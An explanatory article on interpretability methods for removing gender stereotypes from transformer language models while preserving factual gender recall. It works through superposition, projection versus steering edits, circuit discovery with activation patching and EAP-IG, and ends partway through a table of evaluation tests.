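# Removing a learned bias from a transformer while keeping the recall that shares its components

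## How a bias and a capability come to share parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer trained to predict the next piece of text learns whatever regularities help with prediction, including unwanted ones such as an expectation that nurses are women or a preference for the first option in a list. These unwanted regularities are called *learned biases*. Developers can try to train a bias away with new data, or they can edit the network's computation directly by switching off some of its parts or shifting the numbers that pass through them. Editing can also damage useful capabilities, because they often depend on the same parts.

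*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark of gendered predictions, illustrates the problem with a pair of prompts. After "The nurse is nice, isn't", the stereotyped continuation is "she". After "The sister is nice, isn't", "she" is correct, because a sister is female by definition. Linguists call the gender in "sister" lexical and the gender in "nurse" social. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, while social gender varies with time and culture. Being female is not part of the meaning of "nurse", even in a country where most nurses are women.

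The nurse prompt tests the learned bias. The sister prompt tests *related recall*, the knowledge or retrieval ability that uses the same components as the bias and should remain after the bias is removed. *Entanglement* is the degree to which the bias and related recall depend on the same components, so that changing one changes the other. Entanglement appears to be high for gender, since Veloso and Schütze describe stereotyped and factual gender as "severely entangled" in the two models they examined.

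### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. This vector is the initial value of the token's *residual stream*, a running total to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture this way. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The resulting vector at a given token and layer is called an *activation*.

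Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. At token $i$, a head gives each token $j$ up to that point a weight $a_{ij}$, which depends on how well a "query" vector computed at $i$ matches a "key" vector computed at $j$. It then adds up what it reads:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$. The value matrix $W_V$ projects it to a much shorter vector, which holds all the information the head takes from $x_j$. The output matrix $W_O$ maps that vector back to full width, and the head adds the result to the stream at token $i$. A head that attends to "nurse" can therefore carry information about nurses to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

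An MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons measures how strongly the stream matches an input pattern fixed in training, then adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by an "unembedding" matrix that holds one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every candidate next token a score, or *logit*, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each score is a sum too. Write $o_c$ for what component $c$ added at the final token (counting the token's starting vector as one more component), and $u_{she}$ and $u_{he}$ for the columns of the two pronouns. Then

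$$\text{logit}(\textit{she}) - \text{logit}(\textit{he}) = \sum_c o_c \cdot (u_{she} - u_{he})$$

Models also rescale the stream before this step, so the split into contributions is exact only if one treats the scale as fixed.

Some sharing follows from this equation alone. For the model to favour "she" over "he", the nurse sentence and the sister sentence must both move the final stream along the same direction, $u_{she} - u_{he}$. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares directions in the stream to sliders that heads and MLPs adjust as a token passes through the layers. In this comparison, both sentences move the same slider, so an edit that holds it fixed at the last layer removes the fact along with the stereotype. If the two can be separated at all, it is in earlier layers, where the activations still distinguish an occupation from a family relation.

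### The path of a recalled fact

Much of what researchers know about those upstream stages comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". In their account, early layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then passes to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the relevant attribute from the subject's representation.

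Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cancelling the early MLP outputs in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words that the subject's activation encoded by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Attention plays the larger role in the last step, where its outputs ranked the answer first in 68% of GPT-2's prompts and MLP outputs did so in 31%. In about a third of the cases where attention did this, a head encoded the specific subject–attribute pair in its own weights, and the heads with the most pairs encoded hundreds. Deleting one of these heads to remove a single association also removes the others.

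Newer models show the same broad pattern. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models merge the pieces of a name, and later heads move attributes to the final token. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two active sites in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the entity's tokens and one in the middle-to-late layers at the last token.

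Recalling a fact usually depends on several places along the route rather than one. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took 2,000 facts for each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject before the answer became available. They typically needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases, a different and usually deeper set of layers also worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use these alternative routes or use them only when an experimenter blocks the main one. Either way, if someone removes a component to reduce a bias, another route may preserve the related recall, but it may also preserve the bias.

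*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also hints at how a stereotype could use the same attention heads as factual recall. It sorts the heads that extract facts by whether they attend mainly to the subject, the relation or both, and finds that the answer emerges from the sum of their outputs. Subject heads activate on almost any factual prompt and extract attributes irrelevant to the question, while relation heads promote a range of plausible answers without favouring the one that fits the subject. A head that copies "female" from "sister" could plausibly copy it from "nurse" as well, if early layers have added it to the representation of "nurse". This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used facts about companies, athletes and the like, and the model may predict a pronoun after "isn't" through a somewhat different mechanism.

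### Why parts serve more than one purpose

Many attention heads perform more than one function. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "second" after "first"), completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens, and favours numbers greater than a number already in the text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things. The estimate is rough, because it is based on finding only 14 heads whose ten strongest learned features all belonged together, but a separate ablation test confirmed one head's double role. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found that many heads that encode facts also implement several relations, sometimes from quite different categories.

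Similar tasks share more components than dissimilar ones do. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), different knowledge-retrieval tasks shared a large portion of their task-specific heads, while unrelated tasks such as translation often used different ones. Recalling a stereotype about nurses and recalling a fact about sisters are very similar tasks, so they are likely to share components.

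However, a shared head need not do the same thing on every prompt. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models identical facts about a small graph and changed only the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, shifting one early head by a fixed amount moved a later head more than twice as far under one question as under the other (0.0238 against 0.0107 in standardised units), while its effect on a later point in the residual stream shrank. A head's measured role on nurse prompts is therefore weak evidence about its role on sister prompts, so one has to measure both.

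Below the level of heads and neurons lies a more general reason for sharing, which goes by the name of *superposition*: a network represents more properties of its input than its activations have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set it out with a simple model in which the activation is a weighted sum of directions, one per property:

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

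where $f_i$ is how strongly property $i$ is present and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Beyond that some must overlap, and reading off one property then picks up a little of the others.

A plane can store three properties along directions 120° apart. If only the first property is present, with strength $t$, a reading along either of the other two directions gives $-t/2$. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero then recovers all three values exactly. But if all three properties are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Packing more properties than dimensions therefore causes little error as long as the properties rarely occur together.

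Crowding alone forces only a tiny overlap between a typical pair of directions. For $d$ directions of unit length in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs come to at least $d(d-m)/m$. With 2,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is 2,000 spread over about four million pairs, which gives a typical overlap of roughly 0.02. Lack of room by itself therefore does not explain why two particular properties, such as stereotyped and factual femaleness, would lie close together. The more likely reason is that they affect the next word in similar ways, and training has put little pressure on the model to separate them.

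Shi and colleagues warn that a neuron can respond to two properties whose directions don't overlap. Suppose the two directions are at right angles to each other, and each is tilted 45° from the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both properties, so switching off either neuron damages both, but removing one direction leaves the other intact. Whether two properties are entangled therefore depends on the kind of component being changed, which matters when choosing a method.

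### What makes an intervention causal

A head that is active whenever a model writes "she" may be producing the pronoun, or it may be tracking something that occurs alongside it. Similarly, if a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, succeeds, this shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it. Causal evidence requires changing the component while holding the input and everything upstream fixed, and checking whether the output changes.

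Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write such an intervention as $\text{do}(S \leftarrow 0)$, meaning that the experimenter clamps a set of components $S$ to zero regardless of the input. Deleting any sizeable piece of a network does some harm, so they count only the damage beyond that caused by deleting a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. Ferrando and colleagues used a similar control in their Gemma 2 experiments. Pushing the activations along a direction that marks unfamiliar names made the smaller model refuse almost every question about made-up entities, and they ran the same push along ten random directions for comparison.

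This test doesn't show whether a component is specific to a task, which is the question that matters most for debiasing. A component can be causally necessary for a task because it is necessary for nearly everything. Li and Subramani checked six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. Deleting the whole heads and MLP blocks identified for a task lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting those identified for some other task, or 5.4 points more with a second method of identifying them. For single neurons the gap was 29.4 points, so neurons are far more specific. But few of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task mattered for the next. Heads and MLP blocks are more stable across examples but are shared between tasks, so neither kind of unit is ideal for editing.

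### Testing entanglement directly

We would therefore expect more entanglement to cause more collateral damage. For a long time this was only an intuition. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested it in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by building models that differ in how entangled they are. They studied *unlearning*, the removal of a body of knowledge from a trained model, in this case biology.

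The experiment used six models of 254 million parameters each, trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved as a biology subnetwork. In the special training regime, biology articles updated only that subnetwork, and it was switched off for a tenth of the other articles so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. One model never used this regime, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it.

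To check that this worked, the team averaged each article's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the cloud of biology vectors with the cloud of non-biology vectors in three ways. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between them. Maximum mean discrepancy maps the vectors so that differences in the clouds' shapes also count, then measures the distance between the clouds' averages. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random lines and measures how far the points in one would have to move to match the other. By all three measures, the biology vectors separated further from the rest as the special regime took up more of training, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

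Then they unlearned biology from every model by three standard methods. When a model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, they measured how much worse it had become at predicting other text.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other knowledge, most entangled model relative to least entangled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology text while lowering it on other text | about 4 times |
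| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their old values | about 1.3 times, with overlapping error ranges |
| Representation misdirection | Steers activations on biology text towards random directions and anchors the rest | about 4 times, from a very small base |

The effect has the same direction throughout, though the middle row alone is weak evidence. On neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which the methods were not set up to protect, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. The damage from representation misdirection showed no clear order on those subjects.

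Wybitul and colleagues are cautious about claiming causation. Unlike earlier studies, theirs held the data and the unlearning methods fixed, but they could not change entanglement alone, because the special training may have altered other properties of the models too. For example, the training confines biology to a small designated set of heads and neurons. This changes where the knowledge is stored as well as how far its activations lie from everything else, and they could not separate the two effects. They also measured entanglement by the closeness of two clouds of activations, which is a proxy for dependence on the same components. Finally, biology is a whole subject with its own vocabulary, whereas "nurse" and "sister" prompt the same pronoun in the same sentence. That makes the two words more like the neighbouring-subject case, where the results were less uniform.

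## What each intervention removes, in a worked example

How much an edit damages related recall depends on the type of edit as well as the degree of entanglement. An example with two directions shows why. Its numbers are invented for illustration. *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar illustration, in which the task is to remove "red" from an activation that means "red apple" without disturbing "apple".

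### Two overlapping directions

Suppose that one attention head adds the following vector to the residual stream at the last token:

$$x = b\,u + r\,v$$

Here $u$ is the bias direction, along which the head writes stereotyped gender, and $v$ is the recall direction, along which it writes factual gender. The numbers $b$ and $r$ give the strength of each on a particular input. Both vectors have length 1 and the angle $\theta$ between them is 60°, so $u \cdot v = \cos\theta = 0.5$. A real head's output has many more dimensions, but $x$ always lies in the plane of $u$ and $v$.

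This example uses three sentences. "The nurse is nice, isn't" has $b = 2$ and $r = 0$. "The sister is nice, isn't" has $b = 0$ and $r = 3$. A sentence about a sister who works as a nurse has $b = 2$ and $r = 3$.

Later layers read $x$ through its dot products with $u$ and $v$. For the sentence about the sister who is a nurse, the bias reading and the recall reading are

$$x \cdot u = b + r\cos\theta = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5$$
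$$x \cdot v = r + b\cos\theta = 3 + 1 = 4$$

Both readings exceed the true strengths of 2 and 3 because each includes part of the other direction. Shi and colleagues call this extra part cross-talk. The fact that a sister is female adds 1.5 to the bias reading, and the stereotype adds 1 to the recall reading. If the head had never learned the stereotype, the recall reading would be 3, so an edit should aim for 3 rather than 4.

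### Four ways to edit the output

The bluntest edit is to zero the head:

$$x \mapsto 0$$

Setting the head's output to zero makes both readings 0 on every sentence. This edit requires no knowledge of $u$ or $v$, but it also removes everything else the head writes. Experimenters often substitute an average output instead, and the result can depend on which average they choose. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this for the direction along which residual stream activations in Llama 3.1 8B vary most. Setting the coordinate along that direction to its overall average raised the model's loss from 2.60 to 4.61, while setting it to its average for the token position left the loss at 2.60.

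Projection removes whatever part of the output lies along the bias direction:

$$x \mapsto x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists this formula as directional ablation, its other common name. For the sister who is a nurse, the edit subtracts $3.5u$ and leaves $-1.5u + 3v$. The bias reading is then $-1.5 + 1.5 = 0$, and the recall reading is $-0.75 + 3 = 2.25$.

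Fixed subtraction is the simplest form of steering. It removes the same multiple of $u$ from every input:

$$x \mapsto x - c\,u$$

With $c = 2$, this works well on the sister who is a nurse, leaving $3v$, with readings of 1.5 and 3. But the plain sister sentence contains no bias to remove, and there the edit changes the readings from 1.5 and 3 to $-0.5$ and 2. The edit can also make a bias worse. Veloso and Schütze give the example of a pilot, whose stereotype is male and could be written as $b = -2$. Subtracting $2u$ then gives $-4u$, which doubles the stereotype.

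A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, or *feature*, has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that varies with the input. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablate a set of features $S$ by subtracting their contributions:

$$x \mapsto x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

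*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that setting a feature's strength to zero and rebuilding the activation amounts to the same subtraction. Suppose an ideal SAE has a feature with direction $u$ whose strength always equals $b$. Ablating it subtracts $b\,u$ and leaves $r\,v$.

The table gives the bias reading and then the recall reading for each sentence.

| Sentence | Unedited | Zero the head | Project out $u$ | Subtract a fixed $2u$ | Subtract exactly $b\,u$ |
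|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse ($b=2$, $r=0$) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sister ($b=0$, $r=3$) | 1.5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 2.25 | −0.5, 2 | 1.5, 3 |
| Sister who is a nurse ($b=2$, $r=3$) | 3.5, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 2.25 | 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 3 |

All four edits give the same result on the nurse sentence, so a benchmark made up only of such sentences would rate them equally. The differences appear only when the benchmark also includes the sentence about the sister.

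### How the loss from projection depends on the angle

Projection costs recall even on the sister sentence, where there was no bias. To see how much, apply it to $u$ and $v$ separately. It removes $u$ completely and turns $v$ into $v - \cos\theta\,u$. The recall reading of what is left is

$$v \cdot (v - \cos\theta\,u) = 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$$

After projection, an output of $b\,u + r\,v$ therefore has a recall reading of $r\sin^2\theta$, whatever the value of $b$. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) obtain the same factor, $\sin^2\theta$, in *Hidden, Not Deleted* as the squared length of what remains of $v$. At 60°, the remaining vector has 87% of its original length but points 30° away from $v$, so the reading along $v$ is only 75% of its original value.

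| Angle between $u$ and $v$ | Fraction of recall that projection keeps | Unedited readings ($b=2$, $r=3$) | After projection | After subtracting exactly $b\,u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 3.5, 4 | 0, 2.25 | 1.5, 3 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 4.60, 4.73 | 0, 0.75 | 2.60, 3 |

When the directions overlap only slightly, projection removes little of the recall reading, about 7% at 75°. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) used that angle in a synthetic dataset and found that removing the unwanted direction also removed part of the useful one, even when the two properties were uncorrelated in the data. Balancing the data, for example by including as many male nurses as female ones, would therefore not prevent this loss by itself, because the overlap between the directions is enough to cause it.

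It is hard to say which row is closest to a real model. The usual justification for projection is that features lie at nearly right angles. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) treats exact right angles as an idealisation, but cites toy models in which correlated features tended to settle on perpendicular directions. If the directions for stereotyped and factual gender were also perpendicular, 60° would overstate their overlap. Veloso and Schütze's finding that the two share circuits and neurons suggests more overlap, but it doesn't determine an angle.

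### The trade between bias and recall

Projection, fixed subtraction and feature subtraction all remove some multiple $c$ of the bias direction, and differ only in how they choose $c$. After any of them, the readings are

$$\text{bias reading} = b + r\cos\theta - c$$
$$\text{recall reading} = r + (b - c)\cos\theta$$

Raising $c$ by 1 lowers the bias reading by 1 and the recall reading by $\cos\theta$. Exact subtraction stops at $c = b$, which leaves the recall reading at its target of $r$ but the bias reading at $r\cos\theta$. Projection continues to $c = b + r\cos\theta$, which brings the bias reading to zero and lowers the recall reading by a further $r\cos^2\theta$. For the sister who is a nurse, exact subtraction uses $c = 2$ and projection uses $c = 3.5$. Setting $c = 2.75$ would give a bias reading of 0.75 and a recall reading of 2.625, but no value of $c$ gives a bias reading of 0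 and a recall reading of 3.

The leftover bias reading of 1.5 comes entirely from the fact that a sister is female. Whether it is a problem depends on what the later layers that read along $u$ do with it. If they only help to choose the pronoun, the leftover supports the correct answer, "she", and exact subtraction is clearly the better edit. If they also make the model more likely to describe someone as gentle, a sister would still trigger that association after exact subtraction, and projection would prevent it.

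*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the collateral change along a non-target direction as the change in the activation's dot product with that direction. By this definition, exact subtraction changes the recall reading of the sister who is a nurse by −1 (from 4 to 3), even though it leaves $r\,v$ intact and the lost unit was cross-talk from the stereotype. The plain sister sentence gives a cleaner measure because its recall reading has no cross-talk from the stereotype. Its reading changes by 0 under exact subtraction, −0.75 under projection, −1 under fixed subtraction and −3 when the head is zeroed. Related recall is therefore best measured on inputs that don't also evoke the bias.

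### Where real models depart from the example

The example assumes that the experimenter knows $u$ and $v$, that later layers read the output through dot products with those same directions, that the edit affects a single layer, and that the SAE measures $b$ perfectly. Real methods depart from these assumptions in different ways.

Zeroing a head needs none of them because it removes the head's whole output, but a real head's output contains much more than two directions. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compared zeroing with projection, each on 20 of GPT-2's 144 heads. The two sets of heads overlapped heavily but were not identical. Zeroing raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, where lower is better) from 71.4 to 96.3, while projection raised it only to 75.6. Projection also reduced the measured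 gender gap slightly more, from 15.3 to 9.8, compared with 10.5 for zeroing. Jahan had to remove four directions from each head because the difference between "he" and "she" sentences did not lie along a single direction. The study measured general text prediction rather than factual gender, so it supports keeping the rest of a head's output but does not test the $\sin^2\theta$ rule.

Projection and fixed subtraction depend most on knowing the direction, which experimenters have to estimate from data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) shows in an idealised plane that the direction a probe uses to detect a property can differ from the direction that represents it, if a second property overlaps with it. In this example, a linear probe that reports $b$ correctly whatever the value of $r$ must ignore $v$, so its direction is perpendicular to $v$ and differs from $u$. For the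 sister who is a nurse, projecting out the probe's direction instead of $u$ gives readings of 2 and 4. This edit preserves the full recall reading, including the cross-talk, but leaves more than half of the bias reading.

Fixed subtraction also assumes that every input contains about the same amount of bias. Luo and colleagues note that the right strength depends on both the prompt and the concept, so one must either tune it for each case, which is laborious, or accept a poor fit. A partial remedy is to apply the edit only when a detector is triggered. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) includes a version that checks the cosine similarity between the activation and a reference direction. With $u$ as the reference, the similarity is 1 for the nurse, 0.80 for the sister who is a nurse and 0.5 for the plain sister, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave the plain sister unedited.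 If the plain sister's activation were at 30° to $u$, its similarity would be 0.87 and it would be edited too.

How later layers read the output affects every edit that uses $u$. Shi and colleagues point out that the direction along which a layer reads a property need not match the direction of the property itself. If the layers that use factual gender read it along a direction perpendicular to $u$, subtracting any multiple of $u$ does not change what they read. Tiwari and colleagues found a mismatch of this general kind in Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that tracks whether a statement is true. Ablating features that aligned with the probe but had less influence on the model's output shifted the probe's reading by 24% but changed the model's answer on only 6% of statements. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly on both alignment and influence shifted the probe's reading by 5%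 and changed 13% of the answers.

Readers can also be nonlinear. A neuron that responds only to readings above 2 would not respond to the leftover 1.5, so exact subtraction would remove the bias without loss of recall. Samanta and colleagues studied a more extreme case, small networks that stored two properties in opposite directions. Projection should destroy both properties, since $\sin^2 180° = 0$, and removing one direction did raise the average error on the other property from 0.020 to 0.046. Retraining only the output for the unwanted property reduced detection of that property to chance and left the other property's error unchanged. However, the network still contained the unwanted information, and restoring a single number in that output recovered much of the detection.

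The single-layer assumption matters because later heads and MLPs can write the bias back into the residual stream. Siu and colleagues therefore apply projection at the input of every layer and to every attention and MLP output. Projecting the same vector twice has no further effect, so repetition is fairly safe, although it also removes the $u$ part of any recall that later layers add. Fixed subtractions accumulate, so subtracting $2u$ at three layers removes $6u$ in total, unless the layers in between change it.

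Feature ablation depends most on the SAE's *encoder*, which computes each feature's strength. An encoder that took only the dot product with $u$ would give 3.5 for the sister who is a nurse, and the ablation would then be identical to projection. To give 2, the encoder has to leave out the contribution from $v$, which turns exact subtraction into a form of oblique projection. Trained encoders also make other errors. Shi and colleagues describe features that stay inactive on some inputs that contain their concept. The strength is then 0 even though $b$ is 2, and ablating the feature leaves the bias unchanged.

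## Locating the shared parts and testing both behaviours

In the two-direction example, the experimenter already knew where the bias was. In a real model with 8 billion parameters, they have to search for it among about a thousand attention heads and several hundred thousand neurons. The search method affects which parts they find, and so how much related recall the edit removes.

### Swapping activations between paired prompts

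The standard search method is *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one word and saves the activations. They then rerun one prompt, replacing a single component's activation with the one saved from the other prompt. If the prediction shifts, that component carries information about the word that differs.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2 and several other early models. Mediation analysis, a framework from medical statistics, measures direct and indirect effects separately. A drug can affect a patient directly, but it can also cause a headache that leads the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In a language model, the changed word corresponds to the drug, and an attention head or neuron to the aspirin.

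Their worked example starts from "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Three quantities then describe what happened:

- The *total effect* is the proportional change in the ratio when the word changes and everything else follows, here $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.
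- The *indirect effect* of a component is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the component takes the value it has for "man".
- The *direct effect* is the change when the prompt says "man" but the component keeps its value for "nurse".

A component with a large indirect effect is a candidate for editing. On these occupation prompts, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapped the pronoun, and patched the attention weights. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. One of the three strongest heads was already known to link pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Removing this head to reduce bias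 would risk damaging that ability, which a model needs to understand almost any text.

Replacing "nurse" with "man" swaps stereotyped gender for factual gender, so the comparison finds components that carry either kind. A component that responds only to words like "man" and "sister" would still change between the two prompts and could score highly. Finding the components specific to the stereotype also requires measuring their effect on prompts such as the sister sentence.

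### Estimating thousands of patches with gradients

Patching tests one component or connection at a time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or *edges*, between its heads, MLPs, input and output. An edge from $u$ to $v$ means $v$ reads what $u$ wrote to the residual stream. A *circuit* is a set of edges that together produce a behaviour.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write its score as

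$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

$z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $s$, and $z'_u$ is its output on the altered ("corrupted") prompt. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ measures how fast the loss $L$ changes as the input to $v$ changes. For the nurse prompt, $L$ can be the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", so a positive score means the edge supports "she".

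The estimate fails when the gradient is zero at the original prompt. Suppose a component's activation is 3 for "nurse" and 0 for "man", and the preference for "she" rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. Patching the component would lower the preference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the component a score of 0.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five steps, the activation in this example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, which gives an average of 0.2. Multiplied by the change of 3, the score is 0.6, and more steps bring it closer to the true value of 1. Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods as EAP-IG:

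$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

The vectors $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. One pass for the nurse prompt with $m = 5$ goes as follows:

1. Run "The man said that" and save the output $z'_u$ of every head and MLP. Run "The nurse said that" and save $z_u$.
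2. Blend the two prompts' embeddings so that the input is 20% "nurse" and 80% "man". Run the model on the blend, compute the loss, and work backwards to get its gradient at the input of every head and MLP.
3. Repeat at 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% "nurse", and average the five gradients at each place.
4. For every edge, take the dot product of $z'_u - z_u$ with the average gradient at $v$.
5. Average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores.
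6. Run the nurse prompts with every other edge set to its value from the corrupted prompt, and check how much of the original preference survives.

The last step measures *faithfulness*. If the full model's preference for "she" is $b$ on the original prompts and $b'$ on the corrupted ones, a circuit that yields a preference of $p$ has a faithfulness of $(p - b')/(b - b')$. A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

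The method requires two prompts that match token for token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes. Such prompts are easy to write for "nurse" and "man" but harder for a bias such as a preference for long answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies the method beyond gender, to anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. It first checks that the score it uses tracks the model's behaviour.

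On a nurse-and-man task in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that both gradient methods reached a faithfulness above 0.8, though real patching did better for circuits of up to 500 edges. EAP-IG had a clearer advantage over EAP on other tasks, such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark of such tools, that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask located circuits best.

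However, the circuits are not very stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG selects significantly different edges when given new prompts from the same source, and proposes a variant that is at least as stable. Some of the instability remains without the gradient approximation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 small varied from input to input even with exact patching, and a cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits. Small EAP-IG circuits can also perform much worse than the full model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares them with circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that tests edges by intervening on them. In four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy,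 while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. Anyone choosing components to edit should therefore repeat the search on new prompts and prefer the components that keep appearing.

### What each kind of evidence supports

An experiment can show that a component matters without showing what information it carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers often conflate. A component is *necessary* if removing it damages the behaviour. Information is *decodable* from the component if a probe can read it from the activation. Removal is *reversible* if restoring the original activation repairs the damage. The component's content is *transferable* if inserting the activation into a different prompt reproduces the same computation there.

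Quirke tested attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as arithmetic and comparing dates. Removing five heads from a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 for questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 for any other category. The activations contained readable information about the task. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results look like strong evidence that the head selects between addition and subtraction.

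The transfer test did not support that reading. Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But moving in an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying broad context rather than a specific signal to add. None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed. They came from about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and the test had only limited success in recovering signals known to be present, so the result doesn't rule out transferable content elsewhere.

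Removing an attention head might make "she" less likely after "nurse", and a probe might detect "female" in the head's output. Neither result would show that the head carries a stereotype specifically, because it could also carry the gender of words like "sister", which are female by definition. A better test would copy the head's activation from a sentence about a nurse into one about "the person", then do the same from a sentence about a sister. If both copies raise the probability of "she" equally, the head carries female gender whether it comes from a stereotype or from a word's meaning, and removing it would affect the pronoun for "sister" as well as for "nurse".

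### The tests an edit needs

Once someone has edited the chosen components, a lower bias score could have several explanations. Five tests help to tell them apart.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Bias: "she" against "he" after "nurse" | The stereotype remains, or has reversed |
| Related recall: "she" against "he" after "sister", in the same sentence | The edit removed factual gender too |
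| General performance, such as loss on ordinary text | The edit damaged the model as a whole |
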